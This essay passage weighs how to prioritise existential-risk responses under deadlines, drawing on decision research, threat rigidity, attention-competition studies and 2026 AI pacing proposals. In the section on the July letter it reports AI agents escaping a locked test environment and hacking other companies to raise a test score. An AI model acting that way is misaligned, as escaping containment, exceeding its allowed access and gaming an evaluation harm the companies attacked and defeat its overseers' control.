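Both programmes could also use public money to fund more attempts, but money helps less where skilled people are scarce. The hypothetical team of ten could help plan a vaccine portfolio, but it couldn't develop six vaccines itself. To cover many options, a small team has to rely mostly on examining each one briefly at an early stage, or on other groups to pursue the approaches it leaves out.

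### Options nobody has thought of

The models so far assume that the searcher can list every option. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, imagines someone being chased down an alley by masked attackers. She can turn left, turn right or fight. She could also break a weak pipe and spray the attackers with hot steam. She could in theory work this out from what she sees and knows of physics, but it hasn't occurred to her. Many decision theorists think she does nothing wrong by ignoring the pipe, since a person can reasonably choose only among the options she is aware of.

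Thorstad uses the idea to limit longtermism. Suppose a donor has $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. Among all the physically possible uses of the money, there may well be one that would greatly improve the far future, such as treating seventeen particular children on particular days. But the donor is choosing among only half a dozen well-known charities, and it is much less likely that any of those would have such an effect.

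His argument concerns which option is best given what the person knows, but doesn't cover how long she should look for others. In the alley, a few seconds of thought might save her life or let the attackers catch up. How long she should search depends on how good the known options are, as another of Thorstad's cases illustrates. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey to track asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth. For about $70 million, astronomers mapped roughly 95 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. A better method may have existed, but Congress already had one that was feasible and cheap, and had little to gain by waiting for another.

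An unlisted response could be worth far more than the known ones when those are weak or experts disagree about whether they would work at all, as with keeping advanced AI under human control. Studying the known responses more closely won't reveal it. Before comparing options, a team can set aside time to generate new ones, for instance by asking people from other fields or using a method like McCaffrey's generic parts technique. The team can't calculate in advance how many good options it is missing, so it has to judge how much time to spend.

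### When to stop looking

A team has to stop examining options while there is still time to carry out a response, and it may do better by stopping sooner.

Suppose a response's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it takes a month to find out. The team's achievement is the value of its best response multiplied by the number of months left to work on it. If the best so far is worth b and T months remain, another month of searching raises the expected best by (1 − b)²/2 and leaves T − 1 months for the work. It is worthwhile only if

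(T − 1) × (1 − b)² / 2 > b

With 60 months left, the team should keep looking until it finds a response worth at least 0.83. That minimum falls to 0.75 with 24 months left, 0.65 with 12 and 0.54 with 6. A team that starts with 60 months will examine about six responses on average before stopping, compared with about three for a team that starts with 12. A shorter deadline therefore justifies examining fewer responses and accepting a less valuable one, but even a team with 6 months left should reject a response worth 0.4 and keep looking.

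A stricter rule applies when options appear one at a time and a rejected one is gone for good. To have the best chance of picking the best of twelve, a person should let the first four pass and then take the next one that is better than all four. This rule, the standard solution to what mathematicians call the secretary problem, succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. It may be useful for brief political openings, but it fits most research poorly because a team can usually return to an option it examined earlier.

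When several attempts are already under way, the searcher can wait for evidence of which is better before choosing between them. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, which draws on studies of actual projects, describes continuing two or more approaches until the choice is clear. The Manhattan Project did this with the centrifuge. But if any success would do and a second would add nothing, Scherer's rule is to stop after the first success.

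A team can keep looking for alternatives after it commits to one option. If one member of the team of ten does this, the other nine do 90 per cent as much work as the full team would. To make up for that, her search has to improve the response by about 11 per cent on average, for example through a one in four chance of finding something 45 per cent better. This assumes that she finds it early and the others can switch at once. The later she finds it, the greater the improvement has to be, and once no alternative could be ready before the deadline, she should join the others.

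## What time pressure does to people and organisations that must choose

A short deadline can justify examining fewer options, and each less closely. But people in a hurry don't necessarily drop the right ones. They may avoid options they know little about, settle on one before looking at the rest, or repeat whatever worked last time. Most experiments on this use small gambles and time limits of a few seconds, so they are better evidence of how haste affects judgement than of how a ministry behaves with a five-year deadline.

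### Avoiding the unfamiliar

In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people play an online game with four keys. Each key gave a varying number of points, and players had twenty presses per round to learn which keys gave the most. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked over each press. In others they had 400 milliseconds, and a late press earned no points.

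Under the time limit, players earned less, and the odds that they pressed the same key twice running were about 40 per cent higher. They were also more willing to repeat a key that had just given a low payoff. Wu and colleagues measured players' interest in the unknown by fitting a model in which a key's appeal is its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. With unlimited time, 10 extra points of uncertainty (measured as a standard deviation) added as much appeal as 2.6 extra points of expected payoff, compared with 1.6 under the limit. Players with unlimited time deliberately tried less familiar keys around the third press, but hurried players hardly did so.

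The time limit gave players less time to think but left them the same twenty presses a round. Having few choices left can be a good reason to explore less, but it doesn't explain this result. Players took longer when they chose uncertain keys, and Wu and colleagues suggest that sticking to known keys is sensible when there is no time to weigh the unknown. A team with several months to choose has little need to do the same. If its members feel too rushed to think about unfamiliar ideas, they will probably drop the speculative responses first, regardless of merit.

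Haste doesn't reliably make people bolder or more cautious. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) offered 40 students choices between a fixed sum and a gamble. When the students stood to lose money, time pressure reduced the share who gambled from 38 to 32 per cent. When they stood to gain, the share rose from 34 to 40 per cent, though that could have been chance. In a second experiment, where people learned the odds by sampling the options, time pressure had no effect. But in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, Lin and Jia (2023) found that 38 students bet the larger of two sums more often with one second to decide than with two or three. These findings don't show whether an urgent threat will push decision-makers towards drastic measures or away from them.

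### When a simple rule beats a thorough one

Simplifying can be the right response to a lack of time. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986; journal version 1988) used a computer to test ten ways of choosing among two to eight options. Each option had scores on two to eight features, some more important than others. The most thorough rule multiplies each score by the importance of its feature, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. It took about 160 steps on average, where a step is an operation such as reading a number or comparing two numbers.

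Payne and colleagues then cut each rule off after 150, 100 or 50 steps. A rule that ran out of steps had to take the best option it had found so far, or pick at random from those it hadn't yet rejected. The table gives the average results over four kinds of problem, on a scale where a random choice scores 0 and the thorough rule with no limit scores 1.

| Rule | 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps |
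|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every feature of every option | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Take the option that is best on the most important feature | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Eliminate options that fall short on the most important feature, then on the next, until one is left | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Eliminate in the same way down to three options, then weigh those fully | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Accept the first option that passes a minimum on every feature | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

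With 100 steps, the thorough rule still did as well on average as any other. With 50, about a third of what it needed, it did much worse than the two simplest rules that compare all the options, because it had used its steps to assess the first few options fully and had never reached the others. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure, it is better to look quickly at every option than to examine only some of them fully.

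The best simple rule depends on the problem. When one feature mattered far more than the others, choosing on that feature alone scored 0.90 even with 100 steps, compared with about 0.81 for the thorough rule. When the features were closer in importance, choosing on one feature scored about 0.69, and the thorough rule did better. Somebody choosing a response to a threat five years away might reasonably treat whether it could work in time as the dominant feature, and reject every response that could not. That is a poor reason to compare the remaining responses on a single feature if cost, side effects and chance of success matter about equally.

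### Speeding up, filtering and switching

People seem to make some of these adjustments without instruction. In the second part of their research, Payne and colleagues asked 16 students to choose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden behind twenty boxes on a screen, and a box opened only while the cursor was on it. Students had no time limit for half the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. In pilot studies, people without a limit had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

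The limit cut the average number of box openings from 35 to 17, so the typical student could no longer open every box. Students spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also shifted slightly from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome, which is how the simpler rules work. When Payne and colleagues gave ten other students 25 seconds, they sped up but showed only weak signs of filtering and no clear change of method. People seem to work faster first, then ignore some of the information, and switch to a simpler method only if that isn't enough. This order is tentative because it comes from comparing two small groups. Pachur (2022) cites later experiments in which people also relied more on simple rules under time pressure.

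In the first half of the session, the students chose worse with the time limit, scoring 0.33 against 0.63 without it, on a scale like the one in the table. In the second half they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, so a few practice problems had removed the disadvantage. People can apparently learn to simplify well, but these students practised on twenty short problems of the same kind, and anyone choosing a response to an existential risk may have to get it right the first time.

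Time pressure can come from a fixed cut-off or, as in *When time is money*, from a cost that rises the longer a person takes to decide. Choosing on the most important feature also did well in that paper's simulations, and the people in its experiments usually adapted to the pressure.

### Choosing early with time to spare

Stress can lead people to consider fewer options even when they have plenty of time. In *Decision making under stress* (1987), Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some worked under stress they could control, some under stress they couldn't, and some under none. Stressed participants were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they looked through them less systematically, whether or not they could control the stress. How people scanned the alternatives was related to whether they answered correctly.

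Keinan's study is the clearest evidence that urgency can lead people to consider fewer options without good reason. Its participants would have lost nothing by looking at the remaining alternatives, whereas Payne's students didn't have time to. An existential risk is frightening as well as urgent, so a team with a year to compare responses might settle on one in the first month and believe that the deadline forced it to.

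Stress may also affect which risks people consider. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which researchers paired an image that people had learned was safe with electric shocks. Stressed participants were slower than a control group to treat the image as a threat. Setting research priorities is a very different task, but people absorbed by one danger may likewise be slow to notice that another they had good reason to dismiss a few years ago has become serious.

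### Organisations under threat

Organisations may narrow their focus in a similar way. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that when the vital interests of a person, group or organisation are threatened, decision-makers use less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. In their view, both changes push the organisation towards the response it knows best. They based this on a review of earlier research, much of it on stress in individuals, and collected no new data.

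When a danger resembles earlier ones, a practised response is quick and probably suitable. The review *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* makes this point too, but describes rigid responses as often unsuitable for a large, new and unforeseen threat. A health ministry's good influenza plan, for example, could work well in an influenza pandemic but badly against a disease that spreads differently, and many existential risks are similarly unfamiliar.

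Later tests give the thesis partial support. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023), in *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, followed 34 federal agencies from 1998 to 2010. They defined rigidity as a working climate with little employee involvement, flexibility or innovation. Agencies became more rigid when their reputations worsened, and also when their reputations fluctuated, even if the overall trend was neutral or positive. The researchers controlled for each agency's earlier rigidity, because rigid agencies may earn bad reputations in the first place. Rigid agencies probably hear fewer ideas from their staff, but the researchers didn't count how many policies each agency considered.

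Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, came closer to counting the options people consider. She surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to, and tested the theory that people search most carefully under moderate stress. Of her four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered had the expected kind of curved relationship with stress, and the relationship was weak. Opening a plant is also a much milder threat than most that Staw and colleagues had in mind.

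*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than four decades of research on threat-rigidity theory. It concludes that the theory is popular but that researchers have often strayed from its assumptions, and it calls for clearer evidence on which threats produce rigidity and in what circumstances. We can therefore reasonably expect some rigidity from a threatened organisation, but nobody can say how much an approaching existential risk would cause.

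Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied this theory to a company that was cutting jobs, describe the threat as a perceived prospect of harm to the organisation's own interests. An AI company could therefore become rigid because a competitor is catching up, even while its staff openly discuss the danger to humanity. A charity could become rigid because its main funder is losing interest. In either case, managers might say they considered fewer options because of the existential threat, when the pressure came from the competitor or the funder.

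### Fire commanders who consider one option

Some experts consider very few options under extreme time pressure and do well. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires and other emergencies (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). Fewer than 12 per cent of those decisions showed any sign that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suits it.

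Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. If there is time, the commander first imagines carrying the action out. If something would go wrong, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he considers the next action that comes to mind. In Klein's best-known example, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what seemed a simple kitchen fire. The fire barely responded, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out without knowing that the main fire was in the basement, and soon afterwards the floor fell in.

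This looks much like the rule that did worst in Payne's simulation, which was to accept the first option that meets every minimum requirement. But the simulated options came in no particular order, whereas a commander with twenty years of experience tends to think of a good one first. The safety of considering only one option therefore depends on the experience behind it. The evidence is also limited because it comes from interviews after the event, and a commander who briefly weighed two plans might not remember doing so.

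Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of expert intuition, later worked with Klein to establish when people should trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have long practice in it, with rapid and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. A fireground meets both conditions fairly well, because buildings burn in recognisable ways and a commander finds out within minutes whether the water is working.

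Existential risks as a whole meet neither condition. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody has had past cases to practise on. If the world gets through a dangerous decade, people may be unable to tell whether a treaty prevented a catastrophe or none was coming. Advanced AI is especially difficult, because a sign that reliably predicted how one generation of systems would behave may mislead people about the next.

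Parts of the work do meet the requirements. An epidemiologist who has investigated dozens of outbreaks may quickly recognise an odd cluster of cases, and a security engineer may know within hours whether a repair has stopped an attack. In an emergency, such people can often be right to act on their first good idea. But the epidemiologist can't judge from that experience whether money would do more good in disease surveillance or in controls on dangerous research, and the engineer can't judge from his whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. Recognising a familiar situation can justify considering few options within a familiar task, but it does little to justify considering few options when setting priorities, or committing early on a question that nobody has answered before.

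### Remedies that cost little time

The easiest remedy is to screen every known option briefly before studying any closely. A team might also write down why it rejected each option, so that nobody later confuses the options it ran out of time to study with those that would not work.

Organisations can prepare responses before an emergency, when people are calmer. The best evidence comes from surgery. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013), 17 operating-theatre teams worked through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Teams missed 6 per cent of the essential steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. Those were known emergencies with known treatments. For an unfamiliar threat, a single detailed plan could make rigidity worse by giving people a practised response to repeat. Preparing several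 different responses and rehearsing the choice among them would be safer, and would also give people the kind of practice that helped Payne's students.

Another remedy is to assign somebody to argue against the favoured option. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people came up with more and better solutions after hearing from somebody who really disagreed than from somebody they knew was playing the role. An organisation that dismisses its doubters and then appoints a devil's advocate is therefore probably worse off.

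For the hypothetical team of ten, a full day of argument would use less than 1 per cent of six months' work. The larger problem is that the team may not listen to a dissenter. In the three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental*, group members who felt threatened during a disagreement held their first views more firmly and processed information with more bias than those who saw it as a challenge. A dissenter is therefore likely to have more influence before the group commits itself publicly and before its members think their jobs depend on the answer.

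Dissent also has to reach the person in charge, which is harder once control has moved up the hierarchy. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and junior officers to challenge a captain's mistakes. It also recommends the practices of high-reliability organisations, such as well-run nuclear power stations, where in an emergency the decision can pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. These recommendations are based on a synthesis of earlier research rather than a trial, and airlines and power stations can rehearse their emergencies far more realistically than anyone can rehearse an existential catastrophe. But a rule that lets junior staff object directly to the director takes almost no time to adopt, provided the director does so before the emergency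 begins.

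## Whether attention to one threat takes attention from others

An organisation that feels threatened may stop listening to some of its own staff. Critics of the focus on extinction fear that a society preoccupied with one frightening danger will similarly neglect the rest. People who favour concentrating on the gravest danger often think lesser problems use up time and money that it needs. Both sides assume that the total amount of attention is fixed, so more attention to one threat means less for others.

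### When the stock is fixed

"Attention" can mean public concern, space in the media, legislators' time, money or specialists' working hours. Some of these are much closer to fixed than others. A specialist can't spend the same hour on two projects, but somebody who starts to worry about nuclear war may still worry just as much about pandemics.

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities for neighbouring fields. If their combined attention is fixed, one field can gain attention only when the other loses it. But publicity for one may make the whole subject seem more important, so that the total grows and both gain. A fall in one field's share is therefore only weak evidence that the other has taken attention from it. Suppose AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, gets half of all attention to the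 dangers of AI, and publicity about extinction cuts its share to 40 per cent. If the total stays the same, AI ethics has lost a fifth of its attention, but if the total rises by more than a quarter, it has more than before.

### The complaint and its mirror image

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that existential risk from AI makes headlines so easily that people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats. They think it draws attention away from other existential risks such as nuclear weapons, from the benefits of AI such as new antibiotics, and from harms that are already happening. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also distrust some of the people giving the warnings, because technology companies that profit from AI have a conflict of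 interest when they guide debate about its ethics. They want a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other problems.

People who argue that talk of extinction distracts from current harms give many examples of those harms, but they don't measure whether attention to them fell. They cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, in which 58 per cent said it could entrench bias and 55 per cent said it could make fraud easier. If anything, the poll suggests that such concerns persisted despite that year's publicity about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions causation, since the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the boom in AI investment and the growing fear of extinction. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current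 harms.

The opposite complaint is that work on present harms distracts from extinction. The deck-chair complaint is one version, and Rodriguez applies the same reasoning to careers by asking people to leave their work on other important problems and move to AI safety. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, found that most of the accusations came from AI ethics, though he had expected the two camps to accuse each other about equally. In his experience, safety researchers hardly ever object to work on present harms, only to demands that they stop talking about extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, called digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but said that bias also needed urgent action.

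If the total amount of attention is fixed, however, attention to either threat takes attention from the other, so the argument doesn't show which should get more. That depends on how large each risk is and how much good further work on it would do.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risk from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

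The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The only result supporting the complaint came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, although this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the impact rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance.

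Reading five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people raise one concern without lowering another, which legislators and donors often can't do. When experts had to choose, they still didn't agree on one danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by centralised power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. If the experts had picked at random, each area would have received about 12.5 per cent.

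Since the 1990s, climate researchers have studied the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people worry less about one problem when they worry more about another. Earlier research found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. To test the hypothesis during the Covid-19 pandemic, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth the fall was only 0.10 points out of five. In the second survey, after three months of lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33 per cent for Covid. However, climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have offset some loss of concern.

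Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, reached a similar result in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to Covid increased, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it didn't. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

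*Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) presents a model in which a society can respond so sharply to differences in concern that a slight lead gives one issue nearly all the priority. Attention to one threat could therefore shift priority away from another even if surveys showed stable concern, because the change in concern could be too small to detect. The model also suggests that an issue can lose priority without any rival distracting people from it. When people learn to worry about an issue mainly from others in their own group, concern stays concentrated in that group, and an equally severe issue gets more priority.

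### Media and online attention

Online attention to climate change moves much more than worry about it. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent when the pandemic began. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) report in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 per cent in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

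A new threat can also draw attention to a related one. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky to compare each user's activity in the three months before and the three months after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel in February 2026. On average, the new war's share of a user's reposts rose by 2.2 percentage points and the Israel–Palestine conflict's share rose by 0.3 points, while the share for other political topics fell by 3.9 points. The new war's gain was a little over half of that loss, so it may not explain all of it.

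Some of the attention to the new war was additional, because many people who had previously reposted little about conflicts began reposting about it. But nearly half of the users who had concentrated on Russia and Ukraine switched their focus to the new war.

If attention to existential risks follows the same pattern, publicity about extinction from AI might help efforts to address AI bias but harm efforts to address nuclear war or pandemics. Jecker and colleagues' complaint about other existential risks would then be stronger than their complaint about present harms from AI. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about the importance of other societal issues, but their main results concern the risks and benefits of AI.

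Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's analysis of what happened to AI ethics after fear of extinction became prominent in spring 2023. Online searches for most of its leading advocates and organisations held steady or increased, and several advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of growing interest in AI generally. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He acknowledged that he could easily have left other causes out of his model.

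### Legislation and money

Grunewald also looked at policy and funding. In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so fear of extinction hadn't kept the government from addressing those subjects. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies could deal better with present harms. Unlike a summit, which has a fixed number of sessions, a government can add sections to an order, but officials still need time to write and enforce them.

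A policy meant to serve one cause can also harm another without taking any time from it. A reader of Friedrich's (2023) *more evidence x risk amplifies action against current ai* pointed out that some people worried about extinction had wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, so that there would be less racing between them. That would concentrate power, which many people in AI ethics regard as a present harm.

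Funding for AI ethics didn't fall in 2023 either, as far as Grunewald could tell. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows how much these groups would have received if fewer people had feared extinction. Funding for one field is also less likely to reduce funding for another when they rely on different donors than when they share one foundation's fixed budget.

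### Specialists' time

The best evidence of how an emergency affects specialist work comes from the Covid pandemic. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, analysed 3.6 million life-science papers from 2019 and 2020. The number of papers on Covid-related subjects rose 6.5-fold on average, while the number on unrelated subjects fell by 10 to 12 per cent. Publications from clinical trials fell by 24 per cent, and grants also moved towards Covid.

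In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production*, Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021) estimated that nine leading medical journals would have published 1,632 non-Covid studies between February and December 2020 without the pandemic. They published 1,344, or 18 per cent fewer. The Lancet and the BMJ were among the journals that published fewer non-Covid studies, but the New England Journal of Medicine kept up its output of them and added Covid studies.

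Competition for researchers and journal space may not explain the whole fall in publication rates. *Collateral damage* reports that rates fell about as much in non-medical fields as in medical ones. Few non-medical researchers could have switched to Covid, so lockdowns and closed laboratories probably reduced output across all fields.

AI research may be different because its specialists are already divided. Roytburg and Miller observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that work on safety and work on ethics have developed largely in parallel. An extra researcher on deceptive AI therefore won't necessarily have left a project on bias. The two fields are more likely to compete for newcomers who could work in either.

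Studies of public opinion can't show what happens inside a small organisation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. When 80,000 Hours decided to write about AI, its writers had less time for other subjects, whatever the public thought. If three members of the hypothetical team of ten moved to AI bias, seven would be left to work on the pandemic, even if publicity about each problem increased concern about both.

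### Proposals for handling both kinds of risk

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend the methods that companies use to manage risk. The two camps would place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. In the paper's tentative version, extinction from runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. Responses should be proportionate, with effort matched to the level of risk, and aligned, so that responses to different risks fit together. An organisation can tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it.

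Sætra and Danaher give the example of a chemical company that prevents spills now while preparing for long-term changes that threaten its whole business. A large company can usually do both. Proportionality is much less helpful to a laboratory with one qualified engineer, who may achieve little on either problem if she splits her week between them. A grid also ranks risks by size, but the engineer needs to know where her own work would add most. Sætra and Danaher leave open whether attention and resources are too scarce to cover both kinds of risk, and suggest that the camps could debate it. A small team may have to leave one risk to others, as 80,000 Hours did.

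Häggström wants the two camps to unite against people who would develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", so neither camp could get what it wanted. Where both camps face this problem, cooperation does save specialists' time.

Many of the harms AI causes now aren't failures of control. A bank can have complete control of its lending software and still use it to discriminate. Preventing that may require lawyers and social scientists, few of whom could switch to technical work on controlling AI, so the two problems compete less for the same people. Competition is hardest to avoid where both problems require the same skill, such as testing what a model will do in unusual situations, but different tests.

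Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for shared problems in 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. They found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they recommend joint work on these problems. They criticise a division in which one camp handles fairness and the other handles control, because both camps can miss problems that involve fairness and control together. Yet that division saves time, since each specialist needs to master only one field. Their proposed joint workshops and evaluations would take up specialists' time before saving any, which is a greater drawback when the deadline is near.

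Cooperation looks easier in legislation. Friedrich argues that the European Union's AI Act shows how both camps can support a rule for different reasons. Legislators can require developers to provide evidence that they are taking reasonable steps to make their systems beneficial without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. Regulators still have to find people who can judge that evidence.

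## Whether the deadline is fixed and who gets to declare it

Work on different threats competes most for specialists and money when little time is left, so moving a deadline back would ease the competition. People who argue from urgency usually take the date as given. That is reasonable for some threats, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which nobody can postpone. But when the threat is a technology that people are building, the date depends partly on how fast they build it.

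In Lenton and colleagues' formula, urgency falls if people respond faster or gain time. Anyone who treats the time left as fixed has, before comparing any responses, ruled out all those that gain time.

That can be a large omission. In the example of the team of ten, 300 other people already work on the pandemic, so a one-year delay would add 300 person-years of their work. The team has 50 person-years. If it spent them all campaigning for a moratorium on the riskiest laboratory research, it would need only about a one in six chance of gaining that extra year to match its direct work. This assumes that the other 300 people keep their funding and that the moratorium does no harm.

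### The July letter

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

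Mowshowitz reproduces an open letter from frontier lab employees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

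The letter adds slowing down as an option, but signatories did not have to agree that the time to use it had come, or on how far a slowdown should go. One signatory thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban, while another opposed stopping at all. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter too soft. It proposes using the extra time partly for security measures and oversight, which he thinks would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself.

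### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. By September 2026, he thought that an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

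In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
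- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
- Regulators would block models that pass set thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period adds time directly, and the blocking powers would let a regulator add more. But Amodei rejects the largest option, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everybody relevant. Until Amodei answers, readers can't tell whether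 he thinks a global pause would be undesirable or only infeasible.

The waiting period may also gain much less time than he hopes. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated it with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself delayed it by 37 days. These figures exclude any delay the blocking powers might add.

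In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

### The charge of regulatory capture

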